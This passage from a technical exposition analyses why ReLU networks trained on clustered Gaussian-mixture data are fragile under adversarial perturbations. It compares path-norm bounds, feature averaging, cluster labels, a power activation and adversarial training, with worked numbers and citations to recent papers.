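- **One unit per mean, with a bias:** the sum of y_j ReLU(2μ_j·x/d − 1). Each unit switches on only when μ_j·x exceeds d/2. This is the robust network of Frei and colleagues, divided by two.

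In the second network, an attacker starting from a positive mean μ_1 can lower the response of the unit for μ_1 by t and raise the response of each of the 500 negative units by t, which brings the output to 1 − 501t. The output reaches zero at t = 1/501. The perturbation is then a sum of 501 perpendicular vectors of length 1,000/501, so its length is 1,000/√501, or about 45. In the averaged network, the attacker can also use the other 499 positive means, and the length drops to 1,000/√1,000, or about 32.

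The biases in the third network prevent this. A perturbation shorter than 500 changes each μ_j·x by less than 500,000, which is d/2, so it can't switch off the unit for μ_1 or switch on any other. A perturbation of length 500 towards the origin brings the output to zero, but flipping its sign takes a perturbation of length about 707, half the distance between two means.

| Network | Path norm P | Margin divided by P | Perturbation that brings the output to zero | Examples needed for a non-vacuous path-norm bound |
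|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.045 | 22 | 32 | 32,000 |
| One unit per mean | 1 | 1 | 45 | 16 million |
| One unit per mean, with a bias | 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 64 million |

The last column is the n at which 4PB/(γ√n) reaches 1, with B = 1,000 and γ = 1. The most robust network has the worst bound, and the least robust has the best. The path norms in the table leave out the biases. Counting each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1 raises the third network's P from 2 to about 1,000, which makes its bound much worse.

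Margin divided by P is still a valid lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary in every row. It is fairly close for the averaged network and too small by a factor of 1,000 for the third. Using the global Lipschitz constant L doesn't correct the ranking either, because γ/L is about 32 for the first two networks and 16 for the third. L is determined by regions far from the data where all 1,000 units are on. Within 500 of any mean, only one unit of the third network is on and the slope is 0.002, so a certificate based on the local slope gives the full radius of 500.

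No network without biases can fit these means with margin 1 and have a smaller path norm than the averaged network. For any hidden weight vector w, the responses to the 500 positive means add up to at most √500 × 1,000 × ‖w‖. The outputs on these means must add up to at least 500, so the units with positive output weights must have a path norm of at least √500/1,000, or about 0.022. The same bound holds for the units with negative output weights, and the averaged network meets both bounds exactly.

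The stationarity conditions also exclude the third network. Each of its units is on only for examples whose label has the same sign as the unit's output weight, so every term in the formula for b_j is zero or positive. But the network needs negative biases.

### Feature averaging

The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers every stationary point but does not identify the one that training reaches. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that training a ReLU network from small initial weights leads to the averaged network. Early in such training, the hidden weight vectors change direction but stay short. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the means at which it is active, with the negative means subtracted. All these means count equally, so the unit ends up near the average of the positive means rather than near any single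 one.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for gradient descent with a finite number of steps, assuming perpendicular means, σ = 1 and fixed output weights. Each hidden weight vector comes close to a common multiple of the sum of the cluster means that share its label. Test accuracy is nearly perfect, but accuracy under attacks with a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero. The proof requires d at least of order k^10 and n at least of order k^7. With ten clusters and constants of 1, that means 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples. Li and colleagues say these conditions may not be the tightest possible, and they observed averaging with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

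As a remedy, they also tested training the network to predict the cluster instead of the binary label. The network then has k outputs, and its binary prediction is the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones. Under similar conditions, gradient descent now makes each hidden weight vector point along a single cluster mean, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d.

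The finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but fails under adversarial perturbations of radius of order √(d/k), because each of its units still contains the sum of all the means with the same binary label. Gradient descent does not converge to this network, so with cluster labels the implicit bias of training favours robustness.

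In an experiment on real images, ResNet18 networks learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits and to separate two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained with all ten labels were more accurate under l2 attacks than networks trained with only the two group labels. These were empirical attacks on deep networks, so the results support the idea that finer labels improve robustness but do not certify robustness within any radius.

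### A different activation function

Min and Vidal's own remedy is to change the activation function. Their hidden units compute

ReLU(w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1)

For an input x of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU response multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w_j and x. When p is 3 or more, nearby means influence a unit more strongly than distant ones, so the unit tends to settle on a single mean.

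The power also makes it harder to combine many small changes. In the example with 1,000 means, suppose there is one such unit per mean, p = 3, and the response at each mean is 1. An attack spread over all 500 negative means has to raise the sum of 500 small cubes, which takes a perturbation of length about 942. The best attack aims at a single negative mean and has length 707. With p = 1, spreading the attack reduced the length to 45.

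In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of this for trained networks. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) gives a full convergence proof for p above 2. The proof assumes the squared loss, small initial weights with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, little noise and the same number of examples from each cluster. Under these assumptions, gradient flow approaches a classifier that is almost as robust as possible. Min and Vidal also prove that perturbations of √2/2 times the length of the means, or 707 in the example, can make any classifier misclassify a fraction of inputs at least as large as the share with the rarer label.

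On 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with tanh activation and a linear classifier were all less robust than the network with p = 3.

The earlier paper also tested the activation function on real images. With 500 hidden units and standard initial weights, networks that separated odd from even MNIST digits withstood stronger l-infinity attacks as p increased, and those with p above 1 were slightly more accurate on clean images. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory's explanation does not fully apply. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden responses stay more varied when p is larger, and leave this for future work.

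### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training changes the loss, so the maximum-margin theorem for ordinary training no longer determines its outcome. In the example with 1,000 means, suppose the attacker's radius is 100. The averaged network and the network with one unit per mean and no bias then misclassify attacked training examples, and making their weights larger does not correct these errors. The network with biases classifies all the attacked examples correctly, so its robust training loss goes to zero as its output weights grow. It can therefore reach a lower robust loss than the other two, but this does not prove that gradient descent can find it.

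*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves convergence for linear transformers, which use labelled examples in their input to classify a new point. In the case the proof covers, the model turns the examples into a linear classifier. The robust loss is then a convex function of the trained parameters, and gradient flow approaches the best robust classifier given enough data. The robust loss of a two-layer ReLU network is not convex in its hidden weights, so this argument does not carry over.

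Li and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who explain the success of adversarial training in ordinary neural networks by a principle they call feature purification.

### Clusters and real images

Frei and colleagues argue that clustered data are a natural test case, because if inputs with different labels lie close together, no classifier can be robust, however it is trained. But their assumption requires far more than well-separated classes. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine of the angle between any two means can be at most about 0.01, even without noise. If the means are exactly perpendicular, the noise level σ can be at most about 0.017, which puts every input within about 2 per cent of its cluster's mean. Photographs of the same kind of object differ far more than this. With σ = 1, where the noise is about as long as the means, ten clusters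 would need about 51 million dimensions.

Some real data have a weaker form of this structure. After Min and Vidal subtracted the average image from MNIST, two images of the same digit tended to have a large positive correlation, while images of different digits tended to have a small or negative one. The structure is clearer in the features a trained network computes. Min and Vidal found clusters in the features a ResNet152 extracts from Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. Li and colleagues trained a two-layer network on features a ResNet18 computes from CIFAR-10. The two-layer network's hidden weights averaged the class features when there were two labels and separated them when there were ten.

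*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses this structure by training an encoder that maps inputs to an approximate mixture of normal clusters and building a certifiably robust classifier on top. However, converting a robust radius in feature space into one for the image also requires a limit on how much the encoder amplifies changes in its input.

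The number of clusters, k, also matters, because the loss of robustness grows with √k. If the ten digits were ten perpendicular clusters, averaging would lower the radius from about 0.71 to about 0.32 times the length of the means, a factor of just over two. In the example with 1,000 clusters, the factor is about 22. Feature averaging therefore makes a network of this kind very fragile only when the data have many nearly perpendicular clusters within each class.
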